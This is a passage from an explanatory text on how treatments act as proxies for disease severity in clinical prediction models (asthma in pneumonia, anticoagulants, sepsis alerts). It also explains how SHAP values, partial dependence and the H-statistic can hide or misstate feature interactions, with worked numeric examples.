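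Adding diabetes to the features solves the problem only if doctors prescribe insulin without regard to severity. Suppose instead that half of the 200 patients have severe diabetes, with a risk of 40%, and half have mild diabetes, with a risk of 20%. Doctors prescribe insulin to 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones, and insulin again has no effect on the kidneys. The average risk is then (80 × 40 + 20 × 20) / 100 = 36% for patients who take insulin and (20 × 40 + 80 × 20) / 100 = 24% for those who don't. A model that includes diabetes but not its severity would still add 12 percentage points for insulin.

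Measures of severity may not remove the whole difference either. Abegaz and Frietze (2026), in *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes*, studied 3,975 people starting a GLP-1 drug, one of a class of diabetes and weight-loss medicines that includes semaglutide. Their model predicted whether blood sugar would be under control about six months later, using features that included the duration of diabetes and starting HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. The use of sulfonylureas, an older type of diabetes tablet, still ranked second in the SHAP summary plot. Both sulfonylureas and insulin lowered the predicted chance of control.

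Abegaz and Frietze interpret these medicines as markers of more advanced or treatment-resistant disease. That is plausible, because doctors consider more than duration and one blood test when they prescribe. Abegaz and Frietze warn repeatedly against reading SHAP values causally, but in their conclusion they still count treatment-related factors among the "key drivers of glycemic control".

Cancer drugs can mark severity even more strongly. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a model on 195,901 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the six largest contributions came from three drugs used in chemotherapy, two steroids and a drug for nausea. Together they added more than 1.5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5. Caruana and colleagues suggest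 that the doses point to aggressive chemotherapy for a cancer that may not be responding well. They add that the model is not causal and that experts have to infer such reasons.

It is harder to explain why two medicines for the same disease have opposite effects on a prediction. *Machine-learning vs. logistic regression for preoperative prediction of medical morbidity* (Michelsen, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2023) used 18,013 Danish records of hip and knee replacements for training and 3,913 for testing. The models predicted medical complications that led to a hospital stay of more than four days or a readmission within 90 days. The boosted tree model had an AUROC of 0.763, compared with 0.747 for logistic regression.

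In the SHAP analysis, prescriptions for vitamin K antagonists, such as warfarin, and ADP antagonists, such as clopidogrel, raised the risk score. Prescriptions for aspirin and the newer direct oral anticoagulants lowered it. Doctors use both warfarin and the newer anticoagulants to prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, so that diagnosis alone can't explain why one raises the score and the other lowers it. The difference may come from why doctors choose one drug over the other. For example, people with mechanical heart valves generally need warfarin.

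Michelsen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot exclude confounding by indication, and suggest further study of the difference between the anticoagulants. The reductions for aspirin and the newer anticoagulants became smaller when they added long stays without a recorded complication to the outcome, which is a reason for caution.

Confounding by indication is most extreme when a medicine treats the outcome itself. For example, the antibiotic vancomycin is a standard treatment for *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection. *Antibiotic-associated adverse events in bone and joint infections* (Dai, Li and Xiao, 2026) identifies 2,215 reports that mention both in a US database of suspected side effects. The odds ratio between the two was 22.78, where 1 means no association, and 34.0% of the reports listed the infection as the reason for using vancomycin. Among patients with bone and joint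 infections, counting only reports that named vancomycin as the main suspect, the ratio was 0.89. A model trained to predict the infection from records like these could rank vancomycin as a top risk factor.

### Treatment that works

In the 1990s, a US project compared machine learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, including that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

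Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma directly to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their risk below that of pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing problems sooner and get help faster. Here the disease stood in for a treatment that patients would not have received at home.

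The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still chose logistic regression for use with patients. The logistic regression model had learned the same asthma pattern, but the team could correct it by changing one coefficient. They could have corrected the pattern in the neural networks too, for example by retraining without asthma patients, but they could not tell what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned.

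Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 11% of whom died. They used an additive model with a few pairwise interactions so that a doctor could inspect each part as a graph. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects that had gone unnoticed in the earlier project. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care.

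SHAP did not exist in the 1990s, but a summary plot of the neural network might have revealed the asthma pattern as a row with red dots on the left, provided asthma ranked high enough to appear.

Correcting the pattern is harder than finding it. Caruana and colleagues propose deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The records contain too few asthma patients who went without intensive treatment to estimate how far to raise it, so the new value has to come from medical judgement or other studies.

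Caruana also argues that removing such features from the data does not solve the problem. Other features, such as wheezing in the pneumonia data, can carry part of the same pattern. A patient with asthma would also then get the same predicted risk as similar patients without asthma, which may still be too low for someone the hospital is about to send home.

A treatment can also indicate a disease while preventing its consequences. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Disease-Free Survival in Breast Cancer* (Chen, 2026) describes a model trained on 861 patients to predict how long they live without a recurrence after surgery. Endocrine therapy and chemotherapy were among the main contributors in its SHAP analysis, along with tumour stage and a marker of how fast the tumour cells divide.

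Endocrine therapy blocks hormones that some tumours need to grow, so doctors give it only to patients whose tumours have hormone receptors. These tumours tend to have a better outlook in the first years, and the therapy also helps to prevent recurrence. Both facts would lower the predicted risk. Chemotherapy also reduces risk, but doctors tend to give it to patients at higher risk, so the two influences oppose each other. For either treatment, readers cannot tell from a high rank how much of the contribution comes from the drug and how much from the tumour.

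An effective treatment can appear as a sudden drop in a partial dependence curve. Suppose the risk of death without treatment rises steadily with a blood marker, reaching 20% at a level of 5, and doctors start a treatment that halves the risk once a patient reaches 5. Patients just below 5 then have a risk of nearly 20%, and those just above it about 10%. The curve drops at 5, which makes a worse test result look safer.

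In a 2025 paper, Lengerich, Caruana, Nunnally and colleagues used readable models to look for such steps in hospital data and found them near round numbers that doctors use as cut-offs. *Hidden Risk from Round Numbers in Clinical Decisions*, a summary of that work, recommends models that reveal these steps and adjust for them.

Some steps have causes other than treatment. In the pneumonia model, the risk jumped slightly at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. But the later jump could be an artefact, because the estimates were less certain at that age. They propose training the model on another sample to see whether that jump persists. A step that recurs in new data and lies exactly at a guideline's cut-off is more likely to reflect treatment.

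### Where and how closely staff treated the patient

Some medicines mainly show that a patient was in hospital. Chung, Fong and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification*, trained models on the notes that anaesthetists write before surgery. The models predicted a severity grade, which starts at I for a healthy patient and rises with illness. In one patient's notes, a mention of heparin injections pushed the prediction towards a higher grade. Hospitals often give these injections to prevent blood clots in patients confined to bed, who are generally sicker than people who have surgery and go home the same day. Ertapenem, an antibiotic that kills many kinds of bacteria, had a similar effect, while antibiotics with a narrower range pushed the prediction towards grade I.

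That patient had a perforated appendix. The model predicted the highest grade, although the anaesthetist had recorded the lowest. Chung and colleagues found 40 disagreements as large as this one and asked three other anaesthetists to grade the patients from the same notes. Their grades differed from the model's by one on average, while the original grades had differed from it by three. Indirect signs such as heparin can therefore be useful, even when they contradict the recorded grade.

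The amount of care a patient receives can also be associated with higher or lower risk. In the readmission model of Caruana and colleagues, a few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it. Many of the patients with that many visits were on dialysis and saw hospital staff once or twice a week. In the pneumonia model, patients without a recorded blood urea test had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. The dataset recorded a missing test as zero, so a plot would show this as an effect of low urea.

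Sepsis models raise a harder problem, because treatment often starts before the official diagnosis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and Epic, a US supplier of medical record software, offers a widely used model to detect it early. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined how such models perform before clinicians begin treatment. Jenna Wiens, a co-author, says in Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the data behind Epic's model probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". Examples include blood cultures and antibiotics, which patients don't get until they show symptoms. In the same article, Donna Tjandra points out that testing a model on data from after this point can make it look strong, although its warnings would come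 too late to help.

*Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a standard definition that many models are trained to predict. If doctors act this early in practice, a model can "predict" sepsis from an antibiotic order placed hours before the recorded onset.

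In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Epic responded that other organisations had found benefits from the same model, including 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner. Alerts may well help a busy ward even if they partly repeat what one doctor already suspects. But those results concern the effect of using the tool and don't show which information the score depends on.

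### When a proxy is good enough

As Carriero and colleagues argue, a model can predict well even when some predictors have surprising signs, at least in its original setting. In the simulated hospital, older patients are less likely to have kidney disease, so reversing the sign for age would make the predictions there worse.

Caruana adds that whether a pattern is right depends on what the model is used for. An insurer setting aside money for pneumonia patients needs to know how many will survive under normal care, so the asthma pattern makes its forecasts more accurate. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know the risk without intensive treatment, so the same pattern is dangerous there.

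A proxy also stops working when prescribing changes. In the first diabetes example, suppose half of the patients on insulin switch to a new drug that is not among the model's features. Their risk is still 30%, but the model now predicts 12.2% for them. A hospital that monitored only the average prediction might conclude that its patients had become healthier.

Moving the model to a new hospital can cause similar errors. Chung and colleagues used notes from two hospitals in Seattle and did not test their models elsewhere. At a hospital that gave heparin to nearly every surgical patient, a mention of heparin would reveal little about severity. Age would be an even worse guide if someone used the simulated hospital model in general practice, where older people are at higher risk. Testing a model on patients from the new setting can detect such problems, but only under the prescribing habits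 of that place and time.

### Using the score to choose treatment

Even an accurate proxy can mislead a doctor who uses the score to decide on treatment. The doctor needs to know the patient's risk both with and without the treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues call these "potential risks" and use "causal blind spots" for the ways ordinary prediction models fail to provide them.

Including a treatment as a feature can make the treatment look harmful. PREDICT, a model based on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medicine, van Geloven and colleagues obtained a risk of 15%, which fell to 11% when they changed the medicine entry to "no". The difference probably arises because people who take the medicine have had high blood pressure for some time, which raises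 their risk and is not among the model's features. It does not mean that she should stop taking her medicine.

Training only on people who don't take the medicine would not help. The model would again predict about 11% for this woman, because its data would come from relatively healthy people who had not needed treatment. Training only on treated patients has the opposite problem. A review of models for extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, found that all 58 studies included only patients who had received it. Yet the main stated aim of 11 studies was to inform decisions about starting it.

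A developer could also ignore treatment altogether. The model then predicts risk under current care, which includes the benefits of any treatment similar patients later received. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe cholesterol-lowering statins, did not account for statins that people started during the study. A person may therefore have a low score because similar people began treatment in time. A SHAP summary plot cannot show this influence, because the later treatment is not a feature and so has no row.

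Using a score to choose treatment can even make a harmful model look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy only to the cancer patients likely to live longest. Its model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones do, so these patients die sooner without it, and their deaths make the model look more accurate.

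Suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumours and an 80% chance of surviving six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours and a 50% chance with radiotherapy but only 30% without it. When everyone received radiotherapy, 65% survived and the model had an AUROC of 0.66. Under the new policy, only 55% survive, but the AUROC rises to 0.75 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more. The plots would not show the harm either, because the model has not changed.

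Good calibration after deployment is not reassuring either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in the simple setting they analyse, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has been useless for their decisions. If using the model had changed patients' outcomes, its predictions would no longer match them.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to record the diagnosis and include it as a feature, along with its severity and duration. The model then relies less on the medicine as a substitute for the disease, and its predictions are less vulnerable to changes in prescribing. But some confounding usually remains, as with the diabetes medicines in Abegaz and Frietze's model. Refitting without the medicines shows how much the model's accuracy depends on them.

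Developers should also take the features at a fixed time. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend choosing the moment of the treatment decision and using only information available by then. For a sepsis model, this excludes everything recorded after a doctor first suspects sepsis, such as blood culture results and antibiotic orders.

Timing also matters for long treatments. Suppose a breast cancer model counts every patient who ever started endocrine therapy as treated. Patients whose cancer returned before they could start would count as untreated, which would make the therapy look more effective than it is. A strict time limit prevents this error, but it doesn't remove confounding by indication. Michelsen and colleagues used only information from before surgery, but their anticoagulant results are still hard to interpret.

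Another option is to treat the medicine and the disease as one player in the Shapley formula. In the diabetes example with severe and mild cases, a model with only diabetes and insulin as features predicts 36% for patients with both, 24% for those with diabetes alone and 10% for everyone else. The average prediction is 14%, so a single row called "diabetes and its treatment" would show values of +22, +10 and −4 percentage points. Readers would be less likely to blame insulin, but the model would remain just as sensitive to changes in prescribing. Grouping can also hide useful detail, such as the opposite signs of the two kinds of anticoagulant.

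None of these remedies shows what would happen if a doctor changed the treatment. For that, the developer has to model the risk under a stated treatment, an approach called prediction under interventions. If x stands for the patient's features, a for the treatment option and s for the other characteristics that affect both the choice of treatment and the outcome, the risk under treatment a is

risk(a, x) = Σₛ P(outcome | a, x, s) × P(s | x)

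This is the back-door adjustment, applied among patients with the same features x. The last term is the share of those patients who have a given value of s, whichever treatment they received.

In the diabetes example, s is severity. With or without insulin, the risk is 40% for patients with severe diabetes and 20% for those with mild diabetes. Half of the patients with diabetes have severe disease, so the formula gives 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 20 = 30% both with and without insulin. The ordinary model predicted 36% with insulin and 24% without it, because most patients on insulin had severe diabetes and most of those not on it had mild diabetes.

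The developer needs data on severity to make this correction, but the doctor who uses the finished model does not have to enter it. Van Geloven and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the model's features separately from the variables that control for confounding. Unrecorded influences such as frailty can still bias the estimates. If patients start, stop or change treatment over time, the developer also needs repeated measurements and more complex methods.

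Randomised trials avoid this problem for the treatment patients start with, because chance determines who receives it. A standard prediction method applied to trial data can estimate the risk under each treatment. However, trials are often small and exclude many of the patients doctors see, and participants may stop taking their assigned treatment. Researchers have proposed combining trial data with ordinary patient records to extend the results to a wider group.

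## How averages hide interactions

Two features interact when the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of the other. Partial dependence curves and SHAP values both involve averaging, which can hide an interaction or make its effects look small.

### A drug with a flat curve

Suppose a model has two features, a drug and impaired kidney function. Half of patients take the drug and half have impaired kidneys, independently of each other. The model predicts a risk of 20% for everyone who doesn't take the drug. For those who do, it predicts 10% if their kidneys are normal and 30% if their kidneys are impaired. The average prediction is 20%.

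If we set the drug entry to "no" for everyone, the average prediction is 20%. If we set it to "yes", half of the predictions are 10% and half are 30%, so the average is still 20%. The partial dependence for the drug is therefore flat, and a reader could conclude that the model ignores the drug. A confidence band would not correct this impression. With 100 patients, a band that treats the model as fixed would run from about 18% to 22% at "yes". ICE curves do show the split, because half fall from 20% to 10% and half rise to 30%.

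The drug's SHAP values are small but not zero. For a patient with impaired kidneys who takes the drug, learning about the drug first leaves the expected prediction at 20%, so the drug adds 0 points. Learning about the kidneys first raises the expected prediction to 25%, and the drug then adds 5 points. The drug's SHAP value for this patient is the average of 0 and 5, which is 2.5 points.

| Patient | Prediction | SHAP value of drug | SHAP value of kidney function | Effect of switching the drug entry |
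|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, impaired kidneys | 30% | +2.5 | +7.5 | −10 |
| Drug, normal kidneys | 10% | −2.5 | −7.5 | +10 |
| No drug, impaired kidneys | 20% | −2.5 | +2.5 | +10 |
| No drug, normal kidneys | 20% | +2.5 | −2.5 | −10 |

In a summary plot, the drug's row has equal numbers of red and blue dots at +2.5 and at −2.5, so the colours don't show whether the drug raises or lowers the prediction. The row's position also understates the drug's effect. Suppose the model had a third feature, present in half of patients, that always added 6 points to the predicted risk. Its SHAP values would be +3 and −3, so it would rank above the drug, even though switching the drug entry moves every prediction by 10 points.

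Some interactions appear on one output scale but not on another. In the earlier model with age and blood pressure, being over 70 doubles the risk whatever the blood pressure, so the two features interact when risk is measured in percentage points but not when its logarithm is used. The drug's interaction remains on any scale where a higher number means a higher risk, because the prediction falls in one group and rises in the other.

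### SHAP interaction values

In their 2018 paper on TreeSHAP, Lundberg and colleagues proposed separating each SHAP value into a main effect and interactions with each of the other features. They took the formula from an extension of Shapley's rule to pairs of players. For features i and j in a model with M features, the SHAP interaction value is

Φᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (2 (M − 1)!) ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

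The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out both i and j. The last bracket is the amount that i adds when we already know j, minus the amount it adds when we don't. If the two features don't interact, these amounts are the same and the bracket is zero. The 2 in the denominator splits the interaction equally between the two features. A feature's main effect is its SHAP value minus all its interaction values.

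With only two features, S is always empty and the weight is 1/2. For the patient with impaired kidneys who takes the drug, the bracket is 30 − 20 − 25 + 20 = 5, so each feature gets an interaction value of 2.5. The drug's SHAP value is also 2.5, so its main effect is zero. The drug's SHAP value is entirely interaction for the other three kinds of patient too. Kidney function has a main effect of +5 for patients with impaired kidneys and −5 for the others.

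SHAP interaction values take a lot of computation and storage. For tree models, the algorithm runs TreeSHAP twice for each feature, once with that feature known and once with it unknown, so the running time grows by a factor of about M, the number of features. The NHANES I model has 79 features, so it needs a 79 by 79 table for each of 14,407 people, or about 90 million numbers. For models other than trees, the computation can take too long to be practical. Lundberg and colleagues estimated in 2019 that a sampling method would have needed more than three years of processor time to produce precise interaction values for their kidney disease data.

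SHAP interaction values also fail to fully separate main effects from interactions when three features interact. Suppose the drug raises the prediction by 10 points for men with impaired kidneys and women with normal kidneys, and lowers it by 10 for everyone else. Half of the patients are men, and sex is independent of the other two features. For a man with impaired kidneys who takes the drug, the drug's SHAP value is 1.67 points, and its interaction values with kidney function and sex are 1.25 each. Subtracting both interaction values leaves a "main effect" of −0.83, although the drug has no effect on the average prediction. The formula handles only pairs, so part of the three-way interaction ends up in the main effect.

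Correlation can also produce an apparent interaction. In the insulin example, the model ignored the diabetes code. For a patient with both insulin and the code, conditional SHAP gave an expected prediction of 14% with nothing known, 26% with only the code known, and 30% with insulin known, whether or not the code was known too. The bracket is therefore 30 − 30 − 26 + 14 = −12, an interaction of 12 points with an unused feature. With interventional SHAP, the expected prediction is still 14% when only the code is known, so the interaction is zero. The original TreeSHAP can give either answer, depending on how the trees split.

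### Age and blood pressure in NHANES I

In the 2018 paper, Lundberg and colleagues applied the method to a mortality model with 14 features, trained on 9,932 people from NHANES I. They first drew a SHAP dependence plot for systolic blood pressure, with a dot for each person. People with the same blood pressure had different SHAP values, so the dots formed a wide band. Colouring the dots by age showed that high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people than in older ones.

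Colour only suggests which feature causes such a spread, so the next step was to separate out the interactions. The main effect of blood pressure formed a narrow band, and its interaction with age accounted for most of the vertical spread.

The larger NHANES I model from 2019 showed the same pattern. Lundberg and colleagues report that a blood pressure of 180 mmHg added between 0.2 and 0.6 to the log hazard ratio, depending mostly on age. This multiplies the hazard by 1.2 to 1.8.

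High blood pressure has a smaller relative effect in older people, but it could still add more deaths among them. Suppose 2 in 1,000 younger people and 50 in 1,000 older people die each year. Multiplying the first rate by 1.8 adds 1.6 deaths per 1,000, while multiplying the second by 1.2 adds 10. A doctor who concluded from the plot that high blood pressure matters less in old age could therefore be wrong about the number of additional deaths.

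The 2018 paper suggests that high blood pressure is less surprising in older people and may take time to cause fatal complications. Selection could also contribute, because people especially vulnerable to high blood pressure may have died before they could enter the survey as older participants. The plot cannot distinguish between these explanations. Some of the apparent interaction could also come from the correlation between age and blood pressure, because the analysis used the original TreeSHAP. Comparing ICE curves for younger and older people would be a useful check.

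Interaction values can also show clearly patterns that are only partly visible in the summary plot. In the 2019 model, men always had a higher predicted risk than women, but the gap was largest at about age 60. Lundberg and colleagues think deaths from heart and blood vessel disease among men of that age are a plausible reason. In their kidney disease model, a high white blood cell count raised the predicted risk more when blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys normally remove, was also high.

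### Two-way partial dependence

A two-way partial dependence plot shows the average prediction for each combination of two features. If x and y are the values of the two features and z stands for the others,

PD(x, y) = E[ f(x, y, z) ]

The calculation is the same as for one feature, except that the analyst sets both features in every record. Software usually draws the result as a coloured grid or contour map. For the drug and kidney function, the plot has only four cells, with values of 20%, 20%, 10% and 30%, so the interaction is obvious.

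To use a two-way partial dependence plot, the analyst has to know which pair of features to plot. A model with 59 features has 1,711 pairs, and a grid of 20 values for each feature requires 400 predictions per patient, compared with 20 for a single-feature curve. Two-way plots also create more implausible records than single-feature curves, because they change two features at once without regard to the rest.

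Two-way plots can hide three-way interactions, just as one-way curves can hide two-way ones. In the example where the drug's effect depends on both sex and kidney function, the plot for the drug and kidney function and the plot for the drug and sex both show 20% in every cell. ICE curves for the drug would still show that its effect differs between patients, but not which features it depends on.

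### The H-statistic

Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu introduced the H-statistic in 2008 to measure how strongly features interact. It compares the two-way partial dependence with the sum of the two one-way curves. After subtracting each function's average over the patients, which the letter c marks here, the statistic for two features is

H² = Σᵢ [ PDc(xᵢ, yᵢ) − PDc(xᵢ) − PDc(yᵢ) ]² / Σᵢ PDc(xᵢ, yᵢ)²

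The sums run over the patients, and xᵢ and yᵢ are patient i's values for the two features. If the features don't interact, the two-way function is the sum of the one-way functions, so H is zero. For the drug and kidney function, the numerator averages 25 squared percentage points per patient and the denominator 50, so H² is 0.5 and H is 0.71. For age and blood pressure in the earlier two-feature model, H is 0.23. A second version of H measures the interaction between one feature and all the others together, which can help an analyst decide which pairs to examine.

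*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) notes that there is no agreed value of H at which an interaction counts as strong. There is also no general test of whether H differs from zero by more than chance. The existing procedure requires refitting the model without the interaction, which is often impractical for complex models, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024). The same review points out that H does not show the shape of an interaction. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020), an overview for banks, therefore recommends checking the two-way plot as well.

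H can also be high for features that hardly matter. If every effect in the drug example were a hundredth of its size, the predictions would range only from 19.9% to 20.1%, but H would still be 0.71 because its numerator and denominator would shrink by the same factor. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) shows this weakness in a boosted tree model trained on simulated data. Two features interacted in the data, but H ranked two pairs of irrelevant features highest.

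*Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) reports a similar test in which H identified the true interaction but also gave high values to many pairs of noise features. Most of these false interactions disappeared when H was calculated without its denominator, so that it measured absolute size. In the drug example, this version equals 5 percentage points, and it would equal 0.05 points if all the effects were a hundredth as large.

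Correlated features can still produce a false interaction when the denominator is left out. In the same paper, a random forest trained on data with two correlated features showed a moderate interaction between them that was not in the data. The H-statistic is calculated from partial dependence, so it also depends on predictions for implausible patients. In the insulin example, only 4 of 100 patients took insulin without having a diabetes code. If the model predicts 30% for them, as it does for patients with both features, H is zero. If it predicts 50%, H is 0.46, and if it predicts 0%, H is 0.90. The outcomes of four patients can therefore determine whether insulin and the code appear to interact strongly or not at all.

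The overview for banks gives the range of H as 0 to 1, while the survival analysis review says H can exceed 1. H stays between 0 and 1 when the two features are independent, but it can exceed 1 when they are correlated. For example, suppose a model predicted a 10% risk for patients with both insulin and the code or with neither, and a 30% risk for patients with only one of them. In the same 100 patients, H would be 1.72.

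Computing H is slow because the analyst needs the partial dependence at every patient's own values. For 1,000 patients, the two-way partial dependence alone takes up to a million predictions for each pair of features. Analysts can use a random sample of patients instead, but *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022), a survey for the insurance industry, warns that sampling makes the statistic unstable.

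### When the plot rises and the prediction falls

A SHAP dependence plot can mislead readers about which way a particular patient's prediction would move when a feature changes. Eric Günther and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that predicts heart disease in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*.

Günther and colleagues imagine a doctor whose patient is 43 and has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age. In the dependence plot, the values rise with age and reach about zero at 53, so the doctor concludes that the model would give this patient a higher risk at 53. To test this reasoning, they plotted one patient together with the 50 most similar patients. The SHAP values for age rose steadily with age in this group. But when they increased only that one patient's age in the model's input, the prediction fell.

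A SHAP plot for age shows only age's contribution to the prediction. The full prediction is the model's average prediction plus the SHAP values of all the features, and changing the age can alter every one of them. In one example, the SHAP value of chest pain during exercise (angina) varied from 0.3 to 0.5 among patients who had it, so it must have depended on other features, possibly including age.

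Suppose half of patients are older, and half of each age group has angina. A model predicts a risk of 20% for all younger patients, 44% for older patients with angina and 16% for older patients without it. The average prediction is 25%.

| Patient | Prediction | SHAP value of age | SHAP value of angina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, no angina | 20% | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| Older, no angina | 16% | +1.5 | −10.5 |
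| Younger, angina | 20% | −8.5 | +3.5 |
| Older, angina | 44% | +8.5 | +10.5 |

In the dependence plot for age, every older patient has a higher SHAP value than every younger one. But if we change a patient without angina from younger to older, the prediction falls by 4 points. The SHAP value of age rises by 3, while that of angina falls by 7, which the plot for age doesn't show.

The SHAP value of age rises because it combines the change in this patient's prediction with the change in the average prediction. As age increases, the average prediction rises by 10 points, while this patient's falls by 4. With two independent features, the SHAP value rises by the mean of these changes, 3 points.

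An additive model has no interactions for an average to hide. Each SHAP value depends only on its own feature, so all the dots in a feature's dependence plot lie on one curve. The change in height between two points on that curve equals the change in the prediction when only that feature changes. Conversely, if every feature's plot is a single curve, the model is additive.

Günther and colleagues proved an approximate version of this result for a group of similar patients. For each feature, take the variance of its SHAP values among patients with the same value of that feature, and average it over the group. If this average is at most ε for every one of d features, an additive model can reproduce the predictions in the group with

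mean squared error ≤ d²ε

For each value of a feature, the additive model uses the average SHAP value as that feature's contribution. In the drug example, each feature's SHAP values lie 2.5 points above or below that average, so ε is 2.5² = 6.25. With two features, the limit on the mean squared error is 4 × 6.25 = 25, which corresponds to a typical error of 5 points. The additive model predicts 15% for patients with normal kidneys and 25% for those with impaired kidneys, whether or not they take the drug. It is wrong by 5 points for every patient, so its error equals the theorem's limit.

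This guarantee applies only if every feature's plot has a low spread. A narrow band in the plot for age is not enough, because the interaction may show up mainly in the plot for angina. The guarantee also weakens as the number of features grows. If SHAP values typically lie 0.5 points from their average, the limit on the typical error is 5 points for 10 features but almost 40 points for 79. The actual error may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

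Günther and colleagues therefore propose showing the model's actual behaviour in the same plot. They take the patient's 50 nearest neighbours, plot their SHAP values for age and draw a curve through the dots. They then vary the age of each patient in the group, keep the other features fixed, and record how the prediction changes. Two dotted lines mark the largest and smallest changes at each age and form an envelope around the curve, which shows the outer limits of the group's ICE curves after they are shifted to a common reference.

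The curve is a good guide to how predictions change with age in that group only when the envelope is narrow. In the small model with angina, the curve rises by 10 points from younger to older, but the envelope runs from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 24.

The envelope describes only the chosen group, so a different definition of "similar" could make it wider or narrower. It shows the extremes rather than the typical range, so a single unusual patient can widen it. Like any ICE curve, it can also include predictions for implausible patients. It is still a more direct check than the spread of the dots, because it measures changes in the prediction itself.

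### Using SHAP to choose interactions for a falls model

Some researchers use SHAP to find interactions in a complex model and then add them to a simpler one. In *Explainable AI to Guide the Design of Interpretable Prediction Models* (2026), Yan, Machlanski and colleagues did this for falls and related injuries in Lothian, Scotland. Their data covered 220,341 people aged 50 or over, of whom 8,489 (3.85%) had a fall or related injury within a year.

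The researchers started with a Cox model, a standard regression for the time until an event. In its basic form, it adds up a contribution from each feature to get the log hazard, with no interactions. They also trained a random survival forest, a random forest for the same kind of outcome, which can learn interactions without anyone specifying them. They used the forest's SHAP values to decide which features to drop from the Cox model, which features needed a curve instead of a straight line, and which pairs needed an interaction term.

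The revised Cox model dropped 15 of 59 features and added curves for age, frailty, body mass index and neighbourhood deprivation. It also included interactions of age with stroke, osteoporosis, frailty and loop diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid). Its C-index, a measure similar to the AUROC that takes account of when events occur, was 0.719, compared with 0.715 for the basic model. The difference of 0.004 (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.007) means the revised model correctly ranked about four more pairs of patients per thousand. Calibration hardly changed.

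In the version of the method described in an earlier preprint of the study, *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, the researchers chose interactions by splitting patients by one feature, such as age under or over 65, and computing SHAP values separately in each group. If another feature's SHAP values differed between the groups in a statistical test, they added an interaction between the two features. For example, atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, generally lowered the predicted risk in patients under 65 and raised it in older ones.

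That test can also select pairs that do not interact. Suppose stroke adds the same amount to the risk at every age but is more common in older people. More of the older patients then have the high SHAP value that goes with a stroke, so the two distributions differ even though the model is additive. This may help explain why the preprint's method recommended 221 interactions, while the published model has four. The preprint also recommended a curve for any feature whose values had little correlation with its SHAP values. In the drug example this correlation is zero, so the rule would suggest a curve for a yes-or-no feature instead of the interaction the model needs.

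### What a small gain says about interactions

The published gain of 0.004 combines the effects of dropping features, adding curves and adding interactions, so the interactions' own contribution is unknown. In a second analysis by Yan and colleagues, which started with 409 features, the C-index rose from 0.713 to 0.722. The method selected only two interactions but removed 304 features. The calibration slope also improved from 0.846 to 0.952, which suggests that much of the gain came from reducing overfitting.

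The preprint tested the interactions alone in a larger group of 245,614 patients. Adding all 221 interactions to the basic Cox model raised the C-index from 0.805 to 0.811, and the complete set of changes raised it to 0.815. The survival forest, which could use interactions of any kind, reached 0.820. Its 0.015 advantage over the basic model also includes the benefit of curved effects. Unless the forest missed important interactions, accounting for them could improve the ranking of patients in these data only slightly.

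Other studies of large patient databases have had similar results. *A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction* (2026) followed 3.5 million people in Sweden, of whom 142,327 broke a hip. A neural network using 35 features had an area under the curve of 0.87 for fractures within two years, and Cox models performed similarly. The network could learn complicated interactions from so many fractures, but they did little to improve its ranking of patients.

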